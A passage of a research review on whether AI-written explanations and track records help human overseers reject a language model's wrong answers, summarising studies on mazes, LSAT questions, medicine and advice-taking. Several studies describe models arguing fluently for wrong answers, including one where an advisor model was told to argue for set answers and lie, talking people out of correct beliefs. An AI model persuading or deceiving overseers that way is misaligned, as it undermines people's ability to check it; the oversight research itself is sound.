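If one-sided explanations are a problem because a model can defend a wrong answer nearly as well as a right one, an obvious remedy is to show the case against the answer too. The exam problems offer some support for this, since showing arguments on both sides led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 46.9%, compared with 54.2% for the answer alone. However, that difference is also within the range of chance.

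Reasoning traces did about as well overall as arguments on both sides, but people who read traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides would suit work in which accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, and traces would suit work in which rejecting a right one is. Arguments against an answer may also unsettle people who could have judged it without help. Participants who said they knew the solution were right 80% of the time when they saw only the answer and 62% when they saw arguments on both sides, though the second figure seems to rest on only 13 judgments.

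Bansal and colleagues had already tried something similar, showing some participants highlights or arguments for the system's two most likely answers. In a pilot study, this reduced overreliance compared with explaining only the top answer, but in the main study it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They also tried showing the second argument only when the system was less confident than usual. People then agreed less with the system's uncertain answers, as intended, but did not become more accurate, which would also have required them to find better answers.

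The result most favorable to explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave ten LSAT questions to 80 science and engineering students, 20 in each condition. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly. Some students saw its answer and also its explanations, its estimated probability for each option, or explanations by human experts that Bansal and colleagues had used.

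| | Overall accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they cannot simply have become more compliant. They corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers and so accepted at most 52.5%. They were therefore at least 1.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, a higher likelihood ratio than any in the exam study. The groups were small, but a gain of 24 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on corrections alone is less certain, because the paper prints identical test statistics for corrections and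 for overall accuracy, and one of them is probably a misprint.

The prompt given to ChatGPT-5 may help explain this result. Cohen and colleagues asked it to write one or two sentences about each of the four options and how each related to the argument in the question. Students could therefore compare the options, including the correct one when the AI had chosen another. An explanation that defended only the AI's choice would not have let them do that.

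Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the option it chose. In a study with 100 students, those who read the explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only an answer, and corrected just 16% of the model's wrong answers.

In another study, 27 students solved the puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was about 49% after they also saw an explanation, either written or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers more often from the start.

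The contrast between the two tasks is consistent with explanations helping more when they cover every option. But the puzzles also used a different model and were visual, which makes a verbal explanation harder to check. To isolate the cause, an experimenter would have to give people LSAT questions with the same model's explanations of either one option or all of them.

### Making mistakes easy to find

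Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, but it helps little if checking it takes as much work as doing the task.

They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and for some participants it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlights reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Checking a path was much easier than solving a large maze, but only slightly faster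 than solving a small one.

Later experiments changed how easy the path was to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size. Highlights that changed color after crossing a wall reduced overreliance more than plain highlights did. The written directions contained the same mistake as the highlights, but finding it took as much work as solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for being right.

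These experiments show that people do not necessarily accept an answer just because it comes with an explanation. But mazes are an unusually favorable case, because a path that crosses no walls must lead to a real exit. Anyone who checks the whole path knows whether the answer is right, much as with a formal proof. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may have no visible flaw, or a flaw that only an expert would notice.

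People sometimes miss or ignore visible flaws in an explanation. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions reduced agreement, but most people still accepted the answers despite conclusive evidence of an error. The size of the reduction is uncertain because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

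None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, but neither did 9 of the 12 for wrong answers. Finding no contradiction was therefore only weak evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 (12/12 divided by 9/12). That is much weaker evidence than a fluent and coherent paragraph seems to offer.

### Evidence from outside the rationale

An explanation can also help by leading people to information they did not have, as Theta's links did for those who opened them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain the difference. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did.

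Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen, which made it much easier to reach. Only three of their 208 participants never opened a document. The participants also distinguished right from wrong answers better than those in the exam study. Without an explanation, they used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. The ratio was 1.9 with explanations of the verdict and 2.2 with explanations of the system's certainty, so the explanations made little difference. The comparison with the exam study is loose, however, because fact-checking claims may be easier than solving physics problems.

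Explanations reduced how much evidence people looked at. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that had them. Participants who trusted the system more also reported using its explanations more and the evidence less. Looking at less evidence did not measurably worsen decisions, perhaps because the explanations summarized the documents and participants could check any explanation that seemed doubtful. If the summaries were often wrong, the reduction would be more worrying, because fewer people would see the documents that contradicted them.

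Some explanations include evidence about the system's reliability. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that showed how much each fact about a person had contributed to the AI's prediction increased overreliance and did not improve decisions. Other explanations showed two similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's predictions and the true answers. These reduced overreliance, and people using them did better than either they or the AI did alone.

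The two similar cases amount to a tiny track record from a very narrow reference class. If the AI got one of them wrong, people had a specific reason to doubt its answer to the case in front of them. Two cases are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and Chen and colleagues note that other studies of example-based explanations have had mixed results. Their sample was also small, and most participants had experience in machine learning. Still, the result suggests that a case rationale need not compete with the track record if it includes part of that record.

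### When a rationale is informative

An explanation is informative when wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations and the reader can see the difference. Highlighted paths through large mazes met both conditions. The turn-by-turn directions met only the first, because their mistakes were too hard to find. One-sided explanations of exam problems seemed helpful to high school graduates for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so they barely met the first condition, at least for these readers.

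A rationale can also inform readers by giving them something they lacked, such as a source document or a comparison with the other possible answers. Readers still have to use it. Most people used the documents when they were one click away on the same screen, but most did not when they had to follow a link.

A rationale is likely to persuade without informing when a model writes it to defend a single answer, using facts already on the screen, for a reader who cannot check it. These conditions are common in AI oversight because people delegate work that they would find slow or difficult to do themselves.

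Even the more informative rationales in these experiments could not have made up for a poor track record. If a system is right 25% of the time, a rationale must have a likelihood ratio above 3 to make its answer more likely right than wrong. The highest ratio that can be calculated exactly from the published figures is 2.2, for people who could read the underlying documents, and it would raise the probability to only 43%. Experts might achieve a higher ratio, and a rationale whose every step can be checked certainly could. Otherwise, an overseer who finds such a system's reasons convincing should usually still reject its answer or check it another way.

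## Experiments that vary both the explanation and the system's reliability

Whether overseers reject a bad system's convincing answers depends on how much its record still influences them after they read its explanations. Measuring that influence requires an experiment that varies both the explanation and the system's reliability. A few experiments do this or come close, but in most of them people had to discover the system's reliability for themselves.

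### When people can see the mistakes

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested every combination of three classifiers and three explanation conditions in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants first labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's labels and answered again. One classifier labeled 97% of tweets correctly, another 76%, and the third only 3%, because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The paper doesn't mention showing participants an accuracy figure, so they apparently had to judge the classifier from how it labeled the tweets.

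| Average trust rating | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% accurate | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% accurate | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust in the worst classifier. The gap in trust between the best and worst classifiers did shrink, from 1.0 without highlights to 0.8 with faithful ones and 0.7 with random ones, because people trusted the best classifier less, as dilution would predict. But Papenmeier and colleagues compared pairs of conditions and did not test the interaction. With about 32 people per condition, each reduction has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could have produced them.

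People's behavior followed a different pattern. The researchers counted how often participants changed a right answer to match a wrong label. Faithful highlights raised this rate from 6% to 36% with the best classifier. With the worst classifier, the rate was 9% without highlights and 7% with them. Highlights therefore made people more sensitive to the classifier's accuracy, which is the opposite of crowding out, but they did so by leading people to follow the good classifier's rare mistakes. Each participant saw only about one such mistake, so 6% and 36% represent roughly 2 and 11 people.

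Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a bad classifier does not fool people, whatever explanation comes with it. That is probably true for tweets, because most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive and could see the worst classifier fail repeatedly. An overseer who can't judge the answers herself would not have this protection.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues used a harder task, in which people estimated the prison sentences in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of high or low accuracy. People trusted the accurate model more, and their self-reported trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but increased trust in the accurate model, which is again the opposite of crowding out. However, the experiment compared human-like explanations with another type rather than with none, so it does not show the effect of adding either type of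 explanation.

One experiment did find that explanations made people less sensitive to accuracy. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a system's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

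On average, people's own ratings were 15 points away from the accurate scores and 27 points away from the inaccurate ones, so they noticed that something was wrong. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to those scores. Yet the charts contained the same error, and the researchers had designed them so that a comparison with the CV would expose it. For example, a chart might show an excellent grade counting against an applicant. The charts made people feel that they understood the system better, but did not make the wrong scores more surprising to them.

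Hunsicker and colleagues tested the interaction between explanation and reliability, but only in an exploratory analysis after their main hypothesis about explanations failed. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test statistic implies about 0.007. That is still fairly strong evidence that the charts hid errors. It is weaker evidence about track records, because participants received no accuracy figure and saw only three applicants of each kind. They may have rejected the low scores because the scores didn't match the CVs, without forming any view of how often the system was right.

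### When people get an accuracy figure

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) gave people information about a model's performance. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, usually after showing them a model's guess. Some workers also saw a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the model. Others saw a faulty heatmap, which either came from a different model that had learned to rely on the background or was random and highlighted areas away from the face.

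Most groups read a description of the model's performance, but the researchers hid it from two groups with faulty heatmaps. They expected these groups to react more strongly to the faults because they had no other information for judging the model, but hiding the description made no significant difference. Compared with workers who saw only the model's guess, those with random heatmaps gave answers about 0.5 years further from that guess if they had read the description and 0.4 years further if they had not. For the heatmaps that relied on the background, the figures were 0.5 and 0.3. None of the four differences was distinguishable from zero.

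The heatmaps may have crowded out the description, or the description may never have had any influence. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the model's guesses with neither a heatmap nor a description. The same model also made all the guesses, so nobody learned that a model was poor. Some workers seem to have judged the guesses directly. One wrote that the model did badly at recognizing faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

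Rechkemmer and Yin ran the clearest test of whether confidence scores change the effect of stated accuracy. Their 1,224 participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model described as 60% or 90% accurate. Some saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. The accuracy figure had a larger effect on how likely participants thought each prediction was to be right when the confidence scores were high. If information about the case crowded out the accuracy figure, high scores might have reduced its effect. There was no clear interaction between stated accuracy and confidence scores in how often participants followed the model.

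After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had been right about either 55% or 95% of them. This observed accuracy then affected how often they followed the model much more than the stated accuracy did. Confidence scores did not measurably weaken either effect.

Participants whose model did badly on the first 20 cases, but who had not yet learned this, switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. In the earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, which used the same kind of task but showed no confidence scores, high stated accuracy raised switching by about 14 points. Participants in the newer experiment may have relied on the confidence scores partly in place of the stated accuracy, but the two experiments used different models and cases, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

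### Medical students and written explanations

The most detailed evidence on written explanations comes from *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 257 medical students in Wuhan each worked through 15 cases, making 3,855 decisions in total. In each case, they had to choose the right medicine from five options. The language model GPT-4o gave the advice and was right in about 73% of cases. The students had answered 62% of similar questions correctly without help.

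The students divided 100 percentage points among the five options, saw the advice, and then divided the points again. They earned more when they put more points on the right option. Half saw only the advice, and the other half also read a paragraph of medical reasoning for it. The next table shows the average probability students gave to the right option at the end.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
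|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives differences of +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same experiment, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests.

Explanations did the most damage when a student had initially favored the right medicine and the AI recommended a wrong one. In those cases, they lowered the final probability of the right medicine from 36% to 21%. When the student had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, explanations raised that probability from 75% to 88%.

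Explanations helped by 3.3 points on average because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. The AI was also more accurate than the students, so most of this benefit could have come from students simply following it more often, the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified in earlier studies. If the two effects stayed the same for less accurate systems, explanations would do more harm than good below an accuracy of about 44%. For a system that is right 25% of the time, they would lower the average by about 2 points. But the experiment used only one system, so it can't show whether the effects would stay the same.

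### How accurate did the students think the AI was?

Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far the student's beliefs moved, rather than by asking. Their measure, *implied accuracy*, is the accuracy the AI would need for the change in belief to be correct by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the AI has accuracy μ and recommends atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. If atorvastatin is the right answer, the AI recommends it with probability μ. If another option is right, the AI recommends atorvastatin with probability (1 − μ)/4, assuming that it makes each of the four possible mistakes equally often. The likelihood ratio of the recommendation is the first probability divided by the second, so:

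odds after the advice = odds before the advice × 4μ/(1 − μ)

The student's answers give both odds, and rearranging the equation gives the implied accuracy:

μ/(1 − μ) = (odds after the advice ÷ odds before the advice) / 4

A student who raises her probability for atorvastatin from 30% to 85% raises the odds from 0.43 to 5.67, a factor of 13.2. Dividing by 4 gives 3.3, which implies an accuracy of 77%. The paper gives about 85% for the same example, which doesn't follow from its formula. The AI's true accuracy was 73%, so she should have moved to 82%, which means she overreacted only slightly.

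Half of the students saw a single recommendation. The others saw the AI's two leading options with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. The table shows the average implied accuracy for both formats together, and also for each format separately when the advice was wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, both formats | 83.9% | 88.2% |
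| Wrong advice, both formats | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Wrong advice, single recommendation | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| Wrong advice, two options with probabilities | 71.7% | 79.7% |

Khanna and colleagues emphasize that when the explained AI was right, students treated it as 15 points more accurate than it was. However, the gap was already 11 points without explanations. In terms of odds, the explanations added a factor of about 1.4 for right advice and 1.2 for wrong advice. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many students, but they suggest that the typical explanation was only mildly persuasive.

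The paper also concludes that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because they increased belief changes more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But students often favored the right medicine before the AI recommended it, which left them less room to change their minds. Implied accuracy accounts for each student's starting belief, and by that measure the difference between right and wrong advice was 8 points without explanations and 9 with them, so there is no sign that students became less discerning.

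Khanna and colleagues say the harm arises because a language model writes equally good explanations for right and wrong answers. That is plausible, and results from other experiments support it, but they assumed it in their mathematical model and did not measure how convincing the explanations in their experiment were.

### Did the students neglect the AI's track record?

An implied accuracy above 73% would suggest neglect only if the students had known the true figure, but they were told only that the AI's accuracy was above 70% and that its suggestions could be wrong. They also learned the right answer after each case, but 15 cases are too few for a precise estimate, since a system with 73% accuracy will usually get 9 to 13 right.

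The track record the students read was vague, and a student could reasonably have taken "above 70%" to mean 85%, halfway between 70% and 100%. Averaged over right and wrong advice, implied accuracy was about 82% without explanations and 86% with them, so neither group clearly contradicted what it had read. The four-point difference between the groups is better evidence than the amount by which implied accuracy exceeded 73%, because everyone read the same statement about accuracy and the researchers assigned the explanations at random.

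The results for the two formats come closest to showing crowding out. Students were more cautious about wrong advice when it came with probabilities, but this difference disappeared when they also saw explanations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing story makes people forget the uncertainty that the probabilities expressed. The evidence for this interaction is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Nothing similar happened with right advice, where explanations raised implied accuracy by about four points in either format. The formula also leaves out the second option, which gave students in the probability condition another reason to hold back.

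Even if the effect is real, the number that lost its influence was the AI's estimate for a single patient, such as a 70% probability for one medicine, rather than a track record over many patients. People might discount a model's estimate about its own answer more readily than a count of its past mistakes.

The model that Khanna and colleagues propose describes added persuasion. An explanation multiplies the odds that the AI is right by a factor that depends on how good the explanation seems, but not on the AI's accuracy. The track record would therefore matter exactly as much with explanations as without them on the log-odds scale. Testing that prediction would require a second system with a different accuracy.

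### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people a low accuracy figure next to a fluent written rationale. Lai and Tan showed low figures, but never with an explanation. The table shows how close each of the other experiments came to combining a low figure with a fluent rationale.

| | Reliability | How people learned about it | Information about the case | Test of an interaction with reliability |
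|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | 97%, 76% or 3% | By judging 15 tweets | Highlighted words | None |
| Kahr and colleagues | High or low | Over 20 cases | Human-like or other explanations | Explanations raised trust in the accurate model |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Accurate or too low, three cases each | By reading CVs | Bar charts | Exploratory; charts hid errors |
| Chu and colleagues | One model | From a description, hidden from two groups | Heatmaps | Not possible |
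| Rechkemmer and Yin | Stated as 60% or 90% | From the figure, then from results | Confidence scores | No sign of crowding out |
| Khanna and colleagues | One model, 73% | "Above 70%", then from results | Written explanations | Not possible |

The missing experiment would need four groups, each shown a stated accuracy of either 80% or 40%, with or without rationales. Each person should see only one accuracy figure, because people pay more attention to a statistic that varies. The task should be hard for participants to do themselves, or they will judge the answers directly, as they did with the tweets.

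To keep the stated accuracy figures true, researchers could collect 20 right and 20 wrong answers from one language model, each with a rationale. People in the 80% groups would judge 16 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, and people in the 40% groups would judge 8 right and 12 wrong. Across the experiment, every answer would appear with both figures, so the researchers could compare how people judged the same answer and rationale when only the stated record differed. Participants should get no feedback during the task, because it would give them further evidence of the model's accuracy.

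Participants should estimate the probability that each answer is right as well as accept or reject it, since decisions alone could hide crowding out. Asking them what they expect before they see the reliability figure, and what they remember of it afterwards, would identify those who doubted or forgot it. A separate group who never see the figure could rate how convincing the rationales are. Their ratings would give the rationales' likelihood ratio and show how much the rationales should change participants' judgments.

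The low figure is essential because the main theories make almost the same prediction about good systems. Suppose that a rationale multiplies the odds by 1.43, as it did for right advice in the medical experiment. Alternatively, suppose that people average the track record equally with a rationale that seems 90% convincing. These are the predicted estimates that an answer is right:

| Track record | If the rationale multiplies the odds by 1.43 | If people average |
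|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 40% | 49% | 65% |

The two predictions are identical when the system's record is 80%, and only about two points apart at 73%, the AI's accuracy in the medical experiment. At 40%, they differ by 16 points and fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold, so people who averaged would accept the bad system's answers, while people who were merely too impressed by the rationale would still reject them.

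A third pair of groups could read rationales that only restate the answer at length. If these lowered trust in the good system, that would be evidence of averaging.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most of those above. The earlier estimate, based on Yin and colleagues' results, was 120 to 500 people per group, compared with about 64 in the medical experiment. A contrast between 80% and 40% should have a larger effect than the figures Yin and colleagues compared, so fewer people would be needed.

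## Track records learned from experience, with and without feedback

One set of experiments comes close to this design, although people learned each advisor's record from experience instead of reading a figure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool (it goes down). Participants answered each question and rated their confidence. In the first two experiments they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

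Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each. The advisor was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped. It was GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and newer models have since replaced both. Participants read that the advisor might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how many people switched to its side.

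### Four mistakes in a row

Experiment 1 gave 123 students the correct answer after every conversation, so they knew the advisor's full record when they reached the fifth. They had felt very unsure about the fifth question, and the advisor was right about it in roughly half of cases. Afterwards, they rated the advisor on scales from 1 to 7.

| Advisor's record | Switched to its answer on the fifth question | How often it was wrong (7 = very often) | Would follow it in a real situation (7 = very likely) |
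|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The odds of switching were about 12 times as high with the always-right advisor as with the always-wrong one. But most people still followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times out of four.

On a two-option question, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the option it rejects must be correct. Its disagreement should therefore have made people surer of their original answers. Suppose a participant thinks her answer is 60% likely to be right, which is roughly equivalent to the average confidence rating on these questions. Suppose also that she initially considers every advisor accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. After four mistakes, she should give the advisor a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time.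 If it then disagrees with her, the odds that she is right should rise from 1.5 to 7.5, a probability of 88%.

She should then switch only if the advisor's argument had a likelihood ratio above 7.5, and the arguments were far less informative than that. Across the three groups, people switched in 76% of cases when the advisor was right and 82% when it was wrong, so finding the advisor convincing was no evidence that it was right. Participants' accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

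Participants may have recognized the advisor as a chatbot and had good experiences with chatbots before, which could justify following it. For example, someone whose past experience counts as much as seeing 20 earlier answers, 16 of them right, should still expect the advisor to be right 67% of the time after four mistakes. But people with that much trust in the advisor probably wouldn't have rated their willingness to follow it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. However, they gave that rating after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some may have lost trust only then.

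Real systems with poor records are seldom wrong every time, so the advisor that was right half the time may be more relevant in practice. Its record was no reason to follow its advice or to go against it, yet 80% of people still gave up their own answer.

### When nobody reveals the answers

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. On the fifth question, 90% switched to the advisor's answer when the advisor was always right, 88% when the advisor was right half the time, and 89% when the advisor was always wrong. The advisor's record had no visible effect, but this was not crowding out, because the students did not know the record.

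The students evidently trusted the advisors a lot from the start. Without feedback, even the always-wrong advisor was nearly as persuasive as the always-right one had been with feedback, so in Experiment 1 a good record had added little trust and a bad one had removed a lot. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found a similar asymmetry in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, where advisors' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain. But their participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions, while these students readily gave up their own.

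Older research had suggested that people can judge advisors without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's task, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people guessed the dates of historical events and saw an advisor's estimate with a range around it. Without being told the right answer, people can tell that an advisor who dates the signing of the US Constitution to 1450 is ignorant, or that one who gives a range of 900 years is unsure. But an answer to a two-option question cannot be absurdly far off, and a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer.

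Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people can learn about advisors even from two-option questions. Their 46 participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and then saw advice from one of four simulated advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. Both groups gave more weight to the accurate advisors, with no reliable difference between the groups.

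Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people without feedback rely on agreement, especially agreement with answers they feel sure about. With two options, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, then:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here *a* is the accuracy of the person judging and *b* is the advisor's accuracy. The task was hard enough that participants were right about 70% of the time. An advisor with 80% accuracy would therefore agree with them 62% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy 54% of the time. Anyone who trusted the advisor who agreed with them more often would usually choose the more accurate one.

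If *a* is 50%, though, the formula gives 50% for every advisor. This was the case for the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Their confidence was little help, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers also had the advisor disagree in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its record, which removed any remaining clue. The students had four conversations to learn from, whereas each simulated advisor in the dots task gave advice 100 times.

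Experiment 2 was therefore an unusually hard test of learning without feedback. It is still relevant to oversight, because someone checking work she could not do herself has little reason to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

Agreement misleads people when an advisor shares their mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisors' accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, people rated advisors who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far people followed the advice. In a third experiment, advisors were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall. Without feedback, people were most influenced by the advisor who tended to agree when they already felt sure. With feedback, they gave their highest ratings to the advisor who tended to agree when they were unsure,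 and whose advice was therefore more informative.

People treat machine learning models in a similar way. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that when people know nothing about a model's performance, their agreement with it affects how much they rely on it. This effect changes once they learn how well the model does overall. A system that makes the same mistakes as its overseer, or adapts its answers to her opinions, could therefore earn a good reputation without being accurate.

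### Noticing mistakes without distrusting the advisor

The students in Experiment 2 had some awareness of the advisor's mistakes. The first four conversations were about questions on which they felt sure of their answers. When the advisor disagreed with them, the always-right one changed their minds 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. They also rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often, at 4.0 out of 7 compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. But on the fifth question, they followed the two advisors equally.

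Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This caution makes some sense, since people's confident answers were so often wrong. It also means that an overseer could correctly reject several of a system's answers without forming a low opinion of the system.

In Experiment 1, feedback had already tallied the advisor's record, and most people still followed the always-wrong advisor. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) reports a similar result among 175 adults who compared crowd sizes and identified similar-looking animals with a model's help. They trusted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right, even when they had information that the model's confidence was low.

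Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that conversation gave people some ability to tell true claims from false ones. In cases where the advisor's record could not have revealed the answer, the language models changed people's minds 81% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for a wrong one. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.1, at the low end of the range for written explanations of exam problems. The difference was about 17 percentage points for someone who started out 90% confident and 1 point for someone who started out 50% confident.

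Students who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

People who recognized that the advisor was often wrong did not know why. In Experiment 1, students with the always-wrong advisor thought it about equally likely that the advisor had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error might correct the answer and keep using the system.

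### Conversation compared with a bare hint

Experiment 3 comes closest to testing crowding out because some participants got no reasons. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to have a conversation, as before, or to see a hint, which was a single message from an "AI assistant" that named the supposedly correct answer. They also randomly assigned the students to an advisor that was always right or always wrong, and to get feedback or none.

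They also made the fifth question much harder for the advisor to win. It was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a right one.

| | Switched, good record | Switched, bad record | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% | 46 | 2.0 |
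| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% | 19 | 1.7 |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% | −10 | −0.4 |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% | 3 | 0.2 |

The top two rows can distinguish crowding out from added persuasion. Crowding out would make the gap smaller in conversation than with hints, while added persuasion would leave it about the same in log-odds.

With hints, the odds of switching were 0.33 (0.25/0.75) for the advisor with the good record and 0.064 (0.06/0.94) for the one with the bad record, so a good record multiplied the odds by 5.2. In conversation, the odds were 2.03 and 0.27, so a good record multiplied them by 7.6. The gaps of 1.7 and 2.0 in the table are the logarithms of these two multipliers.

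The record's influence was thus slightly larger in conversation, but not significantly so (p = 0.566). The researchers had registered this interaction as a hypothesis in advance. A good record also moved students' confidence toward the advisor's answer more than a bad one did, by 37 points more in conversation and 18 points more with hints. The difference between the two settings was just significant (p = 0.049), although the researchers had not registered this test. On every measure, the record mattered at least as much when the advisor could argue for its answer.

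If conversation had crowded out the track record, for example by halving its influence in log-odds, and 67% of students had still followed the always-right advisor in conversation, about 47% would have followed the always-wrong one. The actual figure was 21%. If conversation had instead added the same persuasion for both advisors, the figure would have been 28%. Conversation multiplied the odds of following the always-right advisor by about 6, and the same factor would raise the share following the always-wrong advisor from 6% to 28%.

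These predictions are fragile because 6% of a group of about 50 is only three people. The published coefficient and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval for the interaction of roughly −1.2 to 2.1 in log-odds, which includes −0.8, the value that would correspond to a halving of the record's influence. The experiment therefore shows no sign of crowding out but does not rule out a substantial amount of it.

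The bottom two rows confirm that people need feedback to learn an advisor's track record. When students got no feedback, an advisor that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations talked 48% of them out of a correct answer they had felt almost certain of.

### Does fluent language hide a bad record?

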